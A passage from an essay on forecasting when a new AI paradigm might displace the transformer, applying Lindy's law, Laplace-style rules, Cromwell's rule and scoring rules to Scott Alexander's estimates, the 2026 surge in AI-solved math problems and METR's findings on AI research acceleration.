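With S = 0 this equals 1, the same failure as with Haldane's prior. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual event, and after N quiet years the rule becomes

P(event within t years) = t/(N + t)

The same formula applies when N is the time since the last event. The record always includes that event because the clock starts there. It therefore isn't evidence of how often such events occur, and the formula uses the virtual event instead.

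Setting t equal to N gives a probability of one half. This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the event comes within N/3 years and a 75 percent chance that it comes within 3N years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without mentioning rates. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. There is a 25 percent chance that they arrived in the last quarter, in which case the time remaining is at most a third of the time elapsed. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By this reasoning, it had a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

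Gott's derivation assumes that the observer arrives at a random time, while Sevilla and Erdil's assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about the rate. AI forecasters don't clearly satisfy either condition, since many of them took up the subject because a paradigm had just succeeded, and they know roughly how often paradigms have succeeded before.

### Alexander's forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander has applied Lindy's law to AI twice, including in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which considers whether AI progress is about to level off. Alexander argues that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend, and that anyone without that understanding should default to Lindy's law. For example, someone who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption within the hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption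 within the hour is likely (the formula gives 60/70, or 86 percent). Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote and, by the same formula, had a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years.

In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applied Lindy's law to the argument that AGI must be far away because LLMs can never become AGI. Scott Alexander disputes only the conclusion that AGI must be far away. The transformer was nine years old, so an equally important advance had a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gave an advance of that size a 25 percent chance of arriving within a little over five years. Some people who expect LLMs to be enough for AGI think it will take about that long too. Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, because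 the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who moves from "we need a new paradigm" to "we have decades" without giving a further reason. The 25 percent itself is much less secure. It depends on which earlier advance the forecaster considers comparable:

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Chance within 7 years |
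|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 78% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 64% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 44% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 4.7 years | 33% |
| Deep learning, on Alexander's date (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 30% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 15% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 11% |

Alexander's list of landmarks includes all of these except AlexNet and backpropagation, which trains a layered network by passing its errors backwards through the layers. One reader thought AGI might need analogue hardware, which would be a bigger change than digital computing, and put the Lindy estimate at about 80 years.

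### Using the whole record

Each row of the table uses a single interval and throws the rest of the history away. The general formula can use all of it. Alexander's list starts with neural networks in the 1950s (say 1955), followed by the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer. That makes three completed gaps, of 12, 43 and 7 years, and nine quiet years since, or 71 years in all. With S = 3 and T = 71, the chance of another landmark is

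within three years: 1 − (71/74)³ = 12 percent

within seven years: 1 − (71/78)³ = 25 percent

The 25 percent point has moved from three years to seven. Sevilla and Erdil recommend including the virtual event even when the record has real ones, although they leave it out of their own calculation for a series of earthquakes in Chile. Including it here raises S from 3 to 4 and the figures to 15 and 31 percent. Adding backpropagation to the list instead has the same effect. The timeline by Baciak and colleagues, with S = 4 and T = 83, gives 13 and 28 percent.

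Alexander's version can also be tested against the past. Suppose a forecaster had used it every year from 1956 to 2023, except in landmark years, to estimate the chance of a new landmark within three years, restarting the clock after each landmark. The 65 forecasts would have averaged 28 percent, whereas a landmark followed within three years in 9 cases, or 14 percent. Three landmarks are too few for a strong test, but the forecasts were too high because the rule gives high estimates soon after a landmark. One year after a landmark, it gives a 75 percent chance of another within three years. It would have given that estimate four times since 1955, and each time no landmark followed within three years.

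Davidson found the same fault in Laplace's rule, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that theirs does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Four calculations for the seven years after nine quiet ones show how much this matters:

| Method | Calculation | Chance within 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous rule | 7/(9 + 7) | 44% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 7/(10 + 7) | 41% |
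| First-trial probability of 1/18.5 | 7/(26.5 + 7) | 21% |
| First-trial probability of 1/50 | 7/(58 + 7) | 11% |

Switching from yearly trials to continuous time changes the estimate by three percentage points, while the choice of first-trial probability changes it by thirty. The last row is probably too low for this question because it uses 1/50, Davidson's optimistic value for a field pursuing one ambitious technology, whereas any sufficiently important method would count as a new paradigm. The third row, which uses the average gap in the timeline by Baciak and colleagues, and the calculations that use every gap give estimates between 21 and 31 percent, a better starting point than 44 percent.

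### When an idea arrives and when it succeeds

Alexander dates the transformer to its first paper, but dates deep learning to around when networks with many layers began to work well, long after people had thought of them. An idea can succeed many years after it is invented. Several people independently invented backpropagation between the 1960s and the 1980s, but it became central to the field only once there was enough computing power and data. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern argues that such delays are normal, and that nearly every famous success had many predecessors who tried the same thing at the wrong time.

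A forecaster has to date paradigms consistently, either by when they are invented or by when they succeed. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer paper. If the next paradigm also needs five years, and nobody has thought of it yet, it would have to be invented within two years to succeed within seven. That lowers the chance of success within seven years from 44 percent to 2/11, or 18 percent.

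But the idea may already have been published. In 2018 few people realized that the transformer had started an era, and the importance of a 2024 paper could be just as unrecognized now. If an idea takes five years to succeed, the lack of a successor in 2026 shows only that no such idea appeared between 2017 and 2021. Success by 2033 then requires the idea to have appeared by 2028. With four years without such an idea and seven more, from 2021 to 2028, for one to appear, the chance is 7/(4 + 7), or 64 percent. The gap between 18 and 64 percent comes entirely from what the forecaster assumes about ideas already in print. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, since most of those five years went into scaling up and the laboratories now have the computers.

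### Objections from readers

Many readers at Astral Codex Ten disliked drawing a conclusion from one data point, and one called it a single step removed from making things up. Others defended the rule as a baseline for people who know nothing else, which is fair, but people do know the dates of the earlier landmarks. Another complaint was that the answer changes wildly with the date of the forecast. In 2007 the rule would have put the next breakthrough 40 years away, and in 2011 only one year away. Someone, apparently Alexander, replied that the aim is to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, and that recent ones should get more weight because conditions may have changed.

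This is reasonable, but it replaces Lindy's law with a judgement about how quickly old evidence goes out of date. Someone who ignores everything before 2010 has one completed gap in 16 years. The chance of a new landmark within three years is then 16 percent, or 29 percent with the virtual event, which counts as much as the one real event in so short a record.

The evidence that the gaps are getting shorter is weak, because only one completed gap is short. With backpropagation included, the completed gaps are 12, 19, 24 and 7 years, and the current one has reached 9. Several readers nevertheless thought that the gaps were shrinking and that a forecast should continue this trend.

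Another reader found it odd that the predicted wait gets longer the longer one waits. The formula does have this property, and its average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly for the average to be finite. A second reader replied with the example of a video game in which defeated enemies sometimes drop a rare item. A player who doesn't know the drop rate and has gone a long time without the item should conclude that it is rarer than they thought. By contrast, someone who has waited 17 minutes for a bus that runs every 20 minutes should expect it soon. Paradigms seem more like the rare item, since they have no known schedule.

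The formula also implies that the event will eventually happen, because t/(N + t) approaches 1 as t grows. Alexander's own post on levelling off gives a counterexample, the airspeed record. Three or four generations of aircraft engine each raised the record, but it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

One reader argued that nearly all AI funding was going to LLMs, so a company promising to match ten-year-old LLMs in a decade's time could not raise any. Alexander replied that investors often fund improbable ideas, and that if scaling stopped working, the laboratories would quickly try the alternatives they already had. Another reader pointed out that Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than a billion dollars for new companies, although others doubted that all four were avoiding LLMs.

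Alexander's reply creates a problem for the forecast. If laboratories will adopt a new paradigm only after the current trend ends, a new paradigm can arrive within three years only if the trend ends in that time. By the earlier post's method, the chance of that is 3/(7 + 3), or 30 percent. For the chance of a new paradigm to be 25 percent, laboratories would have to find a working replacement before the three years were up in five out of six of those cases.

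### Counting effort instead of years

All of these calculations treat 2018 and 2026 as equal, though far more people now work on AI. Suppose that research effort doubles every three years, and that each unit of effort has the same chance of producing the next paradigm. If the first three years after the transformer paper contain one unit, the next two periods contain two and four, and the three years from 2026 will contain eight. The rule then gives

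P(new paradigm within three years) = 8/(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 8/15 = 53 percent

By the calendar, the same three years had a 25 percent chance. The seven-year figure rises from 44 to 82 percent.

The result assumes that a unit of effort is always worth the same, and there is good evidence against this. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?* (2018) discusses an older post by Alexander on computer chips. Transistor density had grown by a steady 35 percent a year, but keeping this up took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. If new paradigms also get harder to find, a better unit might be a doubling of effort. The nine years since 2017 contain three doublings and the next three years will contain one, so the chance is 1/(3 + 1), which is 25 percent again. In the post on paradigms, Alexander answers the worry that researchers have already made the easy discoveries with a similar assumption,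 that growth in their numbers usually cancels this out and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of effort, which is between these two assumptions, the three-year chance is 39 percent.

Counting computation in the same way gives an absurd answer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If every unit of computation were an equal trial, the chance of a new paradigm within three years would be 98 percent. But the same method would have given at least 98 percent in each year from 2018 to 2023, and all six forecasts would have been wrong.

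The repaired version of Laplace's rule has a further problem here, because its first-trial probability must refer to a fixed amount of effort. If 1/50 is the chance for a year of work at the 2017 level, the probability of a new paradigm within three years is 30 percent, but if it is the chance for a year at the 2026 level, the probability is 8 percent. Historical base rates come from decades when the field was small, which favours using the 2017 level, but the chip researchers' experience suggests that the extra effort will produce less than proportional gains.

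### Mathematics in 2026

A steady rate can change sharply, as it has in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four.

A forecaster in the spring of 2026 who took the record year as typical would have expected two resolutions in six months. If problems were resolved independently at that rate, the chance of 32 or more would be less than one in 10^26. This calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate had been constant only because the supply of mathematicians changed slowly. Only 111 of Paul Erdős's problems changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), even though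 a website that collected them drew a growing audience. Some of those 111 had been solved years earlier.

The number of solutions per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one works, and AI raised both. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent, within weeks, using an average of three hours' computing per solution (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and that 90 of the problems were on a list of the 500 most important. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 63 percent of the results were full solutions and only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model did much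 more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

The new rate can't be extrapolated either, because at 32 problems every six months, the 68 remaining on djbinder's list would run out in about a year. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource.

The lesson for forecasters of AI paradigms is that a base rate is only as stable as the process behind it, and AI is now changing the process of AI research. But the same jump is less likely in the search for a paradigm than it was in these problems. OpenAI could choose from thousands of precisely stated questions, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate paradigms, and testing one properly can cost as much as a major training run, because a design that works in a small model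 may fail in a large one.

### Whether faster research brings new paradigms sooner

There is direct evidence that AI research has sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from November 2026, analysed figures OpenAI had published on how well its base models predict unseen text. The models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022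 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

If the search for new paradigms has also doubled in speed, the next three years count as six years at the old pace, and Alexander's 25 percent becomes 6/(9 + 6), or 40 percent. The search may have sped up because the same people and tools do both kinds of work. AI that writes code and runs experiments makes strange ideas easier to test at small scale, so researchers can try more of them.

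Neither of METR's findings measures the search for a new paradigm, which is about as far from a well-specified task as research gets. Genewein and colleagues also note that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come mostly from many small changes rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer, so these gains can accelerate without any new breakthrough. The pretraining result is harder to interpret. A sevenfold acceleration relative to the expected trend suggests that OpenAI found something better than simply adding computation. The published losses do not show whether this was a new kind of network, but if it was, it might itself be the paradigm that people are trying to forecast.

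Faster progress also weakens the motive to switch. Alexander argues that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while the old one still improves with scale, and Rush's pessimism about the transformer wager rested on a similar view that large projects are cautious. If the current approach is improving twice as fast, a rival has to be that much better before anyone commits a major training run to it. Someone who thinks the arrival rate is equally likely to double, halve or stay the same should average 40, 14 and 25 percent, which gives 26 percent, almost the same as Alexander's initial estimate.

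METR's findings justify raising the probability that somebody will soon publish the idea behind the next paradigm, though by less than a factor of two. They justify a much smaller increase in the probability that the next paradigm will displace the transformer within three years, and could even justify lowering it.

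## Cromwell's rule and probabilities close to zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of zero, which is the answer many people would like to give to an ambitious claim, such as that one untested approach will lead to AGI by 2030. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he proposed adding a requirement to the usual laws of probability that if a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have a probability of zero. He suggested the name Cromwell's rule because Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. The rule also excludes a probability of one, which would leave zero for everything else. Lindley exempted questions that logic can settle, such as the value of the millionth digit of π.

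The reason for the rule follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) ÷ P(evidence)

If P(claim) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. If P(claim) is one, the claim's negation stays at zero, so the claim stays at one. Suppose a new design passes ten independent tests, and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. Together the passes multiply the odds by 4^10, or about 1.05 million, which takes a forecaster who started at one in a million to just over 50 percent but leaves one who started at zero at zero. In a later passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley recommended leaving a probability of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts who returned with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

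Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that probabilities of zero and one correspond to infinite log odds. Each piece of evidence changes the log odds by a finite amount, so no finite amount of evidence can move any other probability to zero or one. A forecaster whose probability is exactly zero must have assumed it from the start.

Cromwell's rule excludes a prior of zero but sets no minimum above it, so one in 10,000 and one in a trillion both satisfy it. With the same tests, a forecaster who starts at one in 10,000 passes 50 percent after seven successes, and one who starts at one in a trillion passes it after twenty. Because the rule allows both priors, anyone who thinks one in 10,000 is too low for some approach needs a reason specific to that approach. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman raised a similar point about juries in *Phil/Stat/Law* (2013). If the presumption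 of innocence meant a prior of zero, no evidence could lead to a conviction, so Schachtman asked whether it means a very small prior instead.

A forecaster can also break the rule without explicitly assigning a probability of zero. Lindley gives the example of someone who is sure that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, they still think the next digit has a 50 percent chance of being a one, because they gave no probability to any other bias. Allowing for an unknown bias fixes this, but the forecaster still cannot learn that ones and zeros are alternating, and each further extension of the model excludes some more complicated pattern. In practice, Lindley advised using a simple model but giving it a probability a little below one, and abandoning it if the data look wrong. Forecasters who were certain in early 2026 that mathematicians would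 keep solving famous problems at a constant rate broke the rule in the same way.

### Musk's forecast for OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left the organization in February 2018. On 26 December 2018, he emailed its leaders about its chances against Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. According to a transcription by sdan (2024), he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to them "without a dramatic change in execution and resources" at "0%. Not 1%." He added that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He then told OpenAI to find billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it", according to the emails OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with him.

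The condition is easy to lose. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes it in full, but Tech Emails, an archive of business correspondence, lists the email under a headline that gives OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant and leaves the condition out. The two forecasts can be very different. Suppose Musk thought there was a 30 percent chance of a dramatic change, and a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would become relevant if it happened. Then

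P(relevant) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent

OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies, but this does not show that Musk's conditional forecast was wrong. In March 2019, less than three months after the email, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which let it raise money from investors in exchange for a limited return, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). If that was the start of a dramatic change in resources, Musk's condition was not met and his forecast cannot be scored. As an unconditional forecast, 0 percent would have received an infinite log penalty, compared with 4.61 for 1 percent. The Brier penalties would have been 1 for 0 percent and 0.98 for 1 percent.

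Musk seems to have chosen zero deliberately. In February 2018 he wrote that if OpenAI joined Tesla, its probability of becoming a counterweight to Google would be small, but "It just isn't zero". Yet he ended the December email by saying that he really hoped he was wrong, which makes little sense if the probability is exactly zero. He probably meant that the probability was far too low to make trying worthwhile, which he could have expressed with a figure such as 0.1 percent. Taken literally, his 0 percent means that nothing OpenAI achieved with its existing money and methods could have changed his mind.

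### Whether zero is ever allowed

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of Cromwell's rule called regularity. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) defines it as the requirement that a rational person has a degree of belief of zero only in things they have already ruled out with certainty. David Lewis defended regularity in 1980 on much the same grounds as Lindley, arguing that someone who violates it will stubbornly refuse to believe certain things whatever the evidence. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out an argument from betting. A person whose degree of belief in an event is zero should be willing to give away a ticket that requires them to pay £1 if the event happens, and they can lose money on this deal but cannot gain any.

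The hard cases involve infinitely many possibilities. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it could land heads every time, but the probability of this is below one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, so no positive real number is small enough. Lewis and others proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson replied that infinitesimals fail too. An endless run of heads from the second toss has the same structure as one from the first, so the two should be equally probable. But the run from the first toss needs one more head, which makes it half as probable, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects the premise that shifting the sequence by one toss leaves its probability unchanged.

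Easwaran, like Alan Hájek, rejects regularity and would allow zero in such cases. In reply to Lewis's charge of stubbornness, he argues that if people can learn infinitely precise facts that had a probability of zero, a suitable theory of conditional probability lets that evidence raise other probabilities from zero. If people can never learn such facts, he argues, it isn't stubborn never to believe them. Allowing zero still leaves the problem of how someone can be more confident in a possible event than in an impossible one when both have a probability of zero. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) offers a counterexample to Hájek's and Easwaran's solutions.

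None of this justifies giving a probability of zero to an ordinary forecast, such as whether a named approach will pass a stated test by 2030, because the forecast has two possible outcomes and people will be able to observe which one occurs. But forecasters sometimes need a probability that an approach will never work, however often people try it, and that claim covers an unlimited number of trials.

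### The chance that an approach can never work

Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that success is impossible. It uses a uniform prior for p, the chance of success on each trial, so the probability that p lies between 0 and x is x, and the probability that p is exactly 0 is 0. The prior still satisfies the version of Cromwell's rule that Lindley suggested for continuous quantities, because its density is not zero anywhere. But like the continuous rule for waiting times, it implies that success is certain eventually, even after a million failures. Choosing a lower first-trial probability does not change this, which is why Davidson gave separate weight to AGI being impossible.

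Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys noticed the problem around 1920, while trying to explain how scientists could become confident in a general law. They solved it by reserving part of the prior for the law being exactly true. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, after whom statisticians named the prior that gives zero after a single failure, used a similar mixture in 1932. Lindley (1957) did the same in a study of significance tests, putting some probability on one exact value and spreading the rest over an interval.

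To apply this to an AI approach, let c be the prior probability that it is impossible, so that p = 0, and spread the remaining 1 − c uniformly. If the approach is impossible, n failures in a row are certain. If it is possible, they have a probability of 1/(n + 1), as before. By Bayes' theorem,

P(possible | n failures) = [(1 − c)/(n + 1)] ÷ [c + (1 − c)/(n + 1)] = (1 − c)/(1 + cn)

If the approach is possible, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance. Multiplying the two gives

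P(next succeeds) = (1 − c)/[(1 + cn)(n + 2)]

With c = 1/2, the probability that the approach is possible is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)². After ten failures this is 1/144, or 0.7 percent, compared with 8.3 percent from Laplace's rule. Other values of c give:

| Prior probability of impossibility | After ten failures | Chance that the next trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
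| 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 79% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 92% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.08% |

The estimate can recover, since a single success rules out p = 0. If the eleventh trial succeeds, every forecaster in the table moves to 2/13, or 15 percent, for the twelfth. Someone with c = 1 would have no way to update, because they had given that success a probability of zero.

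The drop to 0.7 percent depends on the choice of prior. Under the uniform prior, an approach that can work will probably work soon, so ten failures are strong evidence that it can't. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 for approaches that are possible, ten failures have a probability of 299/309, or 97 percent, even if the approach can work. They raise the probability that it is impossible only from 50 to 50.8 percent. The chance of success on the next trial is then 0.16 percent, half of the 0.32 percent that the same forecaster would give without the point mass. Similarly, if Davidson's 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible is used with the same first-trial probability, 70 years of failure raise that weight only to 12 percent.

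Many approaches are impossible on the computers of their time, but few are impossible on any computer that could ever be built. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later released, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that people usually judge a problem to be hard because clever people have failed at it for a long time. Sutskever argued that neural networks had been the right idea but had needed modern hardware. If so, their early failures were poor evidence about how they would perform on later machines, as with the light bulb. A forecaster should therefore lower c when the conditions that explained the failures change.

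### When 0.1 percent scores better than 10 percent

Suppose that one forecaster gives each event in a large group a probability of 0.1 percent, another gives each 10 percent, and a share q of the events happens. Under the Brier score, a forecast of p has an average penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, so the forecast closer to q does better. The two forecasts score equally when q is 5.05 percent, halfway between them.

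On the log score, the forecast of 0.1 percent costs ln(0.1/0.001) = 4.605 more than the forecast of 10 percent when the event happens, and saves ln(0.999/0.9) = 0.104 when it does not. The two are equal when

4.605q = 0.104(1 − q)

which gives q = 2.2 percent. One event that happens cancels the advantage from 44 that do not. If the true share is 3 percent, the forecaster who said 0.1 percent wins on the Brier score and loses on the log score, although 3 percent would have beaten both of them on either.

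More extreme forecasts have lower break-even points on the log score, while on the Brier score the break-even point hardly moves:

| Forecast compared with 10% | Better on the Brier score if the true share is below | Better on the log score if the true share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 5.005% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 5% | Never, unless the event cannot happen |

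A forecaster who expects to be graded by Brier score has little incentive to follow Cromwell's rule, because saying zero instead of 0.1 percent adds only 0.002 to the penalty even if the event happens.

Showing that a probability is as low as 0.1 percent takes a lot of data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a shortcut called the Rule of Three. If something has never happened in n independent trials, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its probability is approximately 3/n. Getting that bound down to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials without a success. Getting it down to 2.2 percent, the probability below which a forecast of 0.1 percent has a better expected log score than a forecast of 10 percent, takes about 135. AI has not had 3,000 comparable attempts at a new paradigm, so anyone who gives one a 0.1 percent chance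 is relying mostly on an argument about how the approach works, or on a prior that was already low.

### Errors in the argument behind the number

An argument can be wrong, and when it implies a very small probability, the chance of an error may be much larger than the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only P(X | A), while the reader wants

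P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10 percent.

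Ord and colleagues think that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into calculation, model and theory. Their example of calculation errors comes from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases even though lives depend on it. Their example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside.

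Their main case was particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in New York below two in a billion per year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The survival of the Earth and Moon was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been around to observe their destruction. For the more powerful collider at CERN, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, which is far lower than the chance of an error in any chain of human reasoning.

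Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for unknown errors should raise an estimate that is already close to zero, because nearly any alternative is higher. The same reasoning would lower an estimate close to one. Ord and colleagues also allow for an error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion probability still becomes about one in ten million.

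The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. A safety argument can be flawed even when the thing it defends is safe. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the Brookhaven argument, for example, their bound on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. If P(X | not A) were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction would make no difference.

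For a new AI approach, P(X | not A) is roughly what the forecaster would say without the argument, so a base rate can supply it. Suppose someone multiplies the steps in a chain and gets a 0.01 percent chance of success. They think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain leaves out something important, such as another route to the same result, and would give the approach 2 percent if it did. Their estimate should then be

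0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.21 percent

which is about 20 times the figure from the chain. To stay below 0.1 percent, they would need to be more than 95 percent sure of the argument. But if the figure without the argument were 1/300, they could stay below 0.1 percent with nearly a 30 percent chance of being wrong. Model error is a strong objection to someone who argues a fairly plausible claim down to almost nothing, and a weak one when the claim was improbable to begin with.

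A second argument can help if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of failing will both fail only 1 percent of the time. Two arguments against an AI approach often share an assumption, such as that computation will stay expensive, in which case the second adds much less. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, warns that forecasts of unprecedented events depend heavily on the forecaster's presuppositions, and recommends considering the question from several perspectives.

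### Claims that deserve very small probabilities

People can reliably estimate some tiny probabilities. Ord and colleagues concede, following Yudkowsky, that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. A ticket's chance of winning stays tiny even if the argument for that estimate is flawed, because a mistake about how the draw works would not usually favour that particular ticket.

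Many claims about AI are very specific, like a claim that a particular lottery ticket will win. The claim that some new approach will displace the transformer by 2033 is broad, and the calculations in the previous section gave about 20 to 30 percent for something similar. The claim that the approach will come from one particular paper, out of the thousands that researchers publish each year, is far narrower. Unless something sets the paper apart, a probability of one in 10,000 or less is reasonable. The possibility of an unknown error does not justify raising it to 1 percent, because the same reasoning would apply to every other paper, and thousands of papers cannot each have a 1 percent chance of being the source of that approach.

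Raising small probabilities to be on the safe side can also do harm. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first baby to do so after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. To find the probability that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no known false positives. The Rule of Three gives a cautious upper bound of 3/13,000. Since only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, this implies a 1.7 percent chance that Casey had it (the paper gives 1.8). Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior based on medical experts' advice, equivalent to a first-trial probability of 1/1000. After 13,000 negatives, this prior gives a false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a 5.3 percent chance that Casey had the disorder, about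 three times the chance implied by the cautious bound.

Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in the same way about what being conservative meant. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid instead. This means giving the probability you believe and how uncertain you are about it, and taking the consequences of mistakes into account when you decide what to do.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for examining extreme risks, considers the objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost everything, because any action might conceivably cause an enormous disaster. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil. Because there is no plausible mechanism by which this could destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A proposed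 AI approach differs from the pencil if there is some reason, however weak, to expect it to work.

Funders can lose a lot of money by treating a 0.1 percent chance as 1 percent. Suppose 200 proposals each have a 0.1 percent chance of producing something worth $1 billion, and each costs $5 million to try. The expected value of each proposal is $1 million, so none is worth funding. If an adviser rounds each probability up to 1 percent out of caution, the expected value appears to be $10 million, and all 200 seem worth funding. Funding them would cost $1 billion for an expected return of $200 million. At 0.1 percent, a funder could still justify trying any proposal that cost up to $1 million, whereas at zero the funder could not justify spending anything.

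## Dividing probability among competing approaches

A funder who judges 200 proposals one at a time can easily give them probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, which cannot be right if the approaches are competing to become the standard one. It may therefore be quite likely that some new approach will win, even though each named one is unlikely to.

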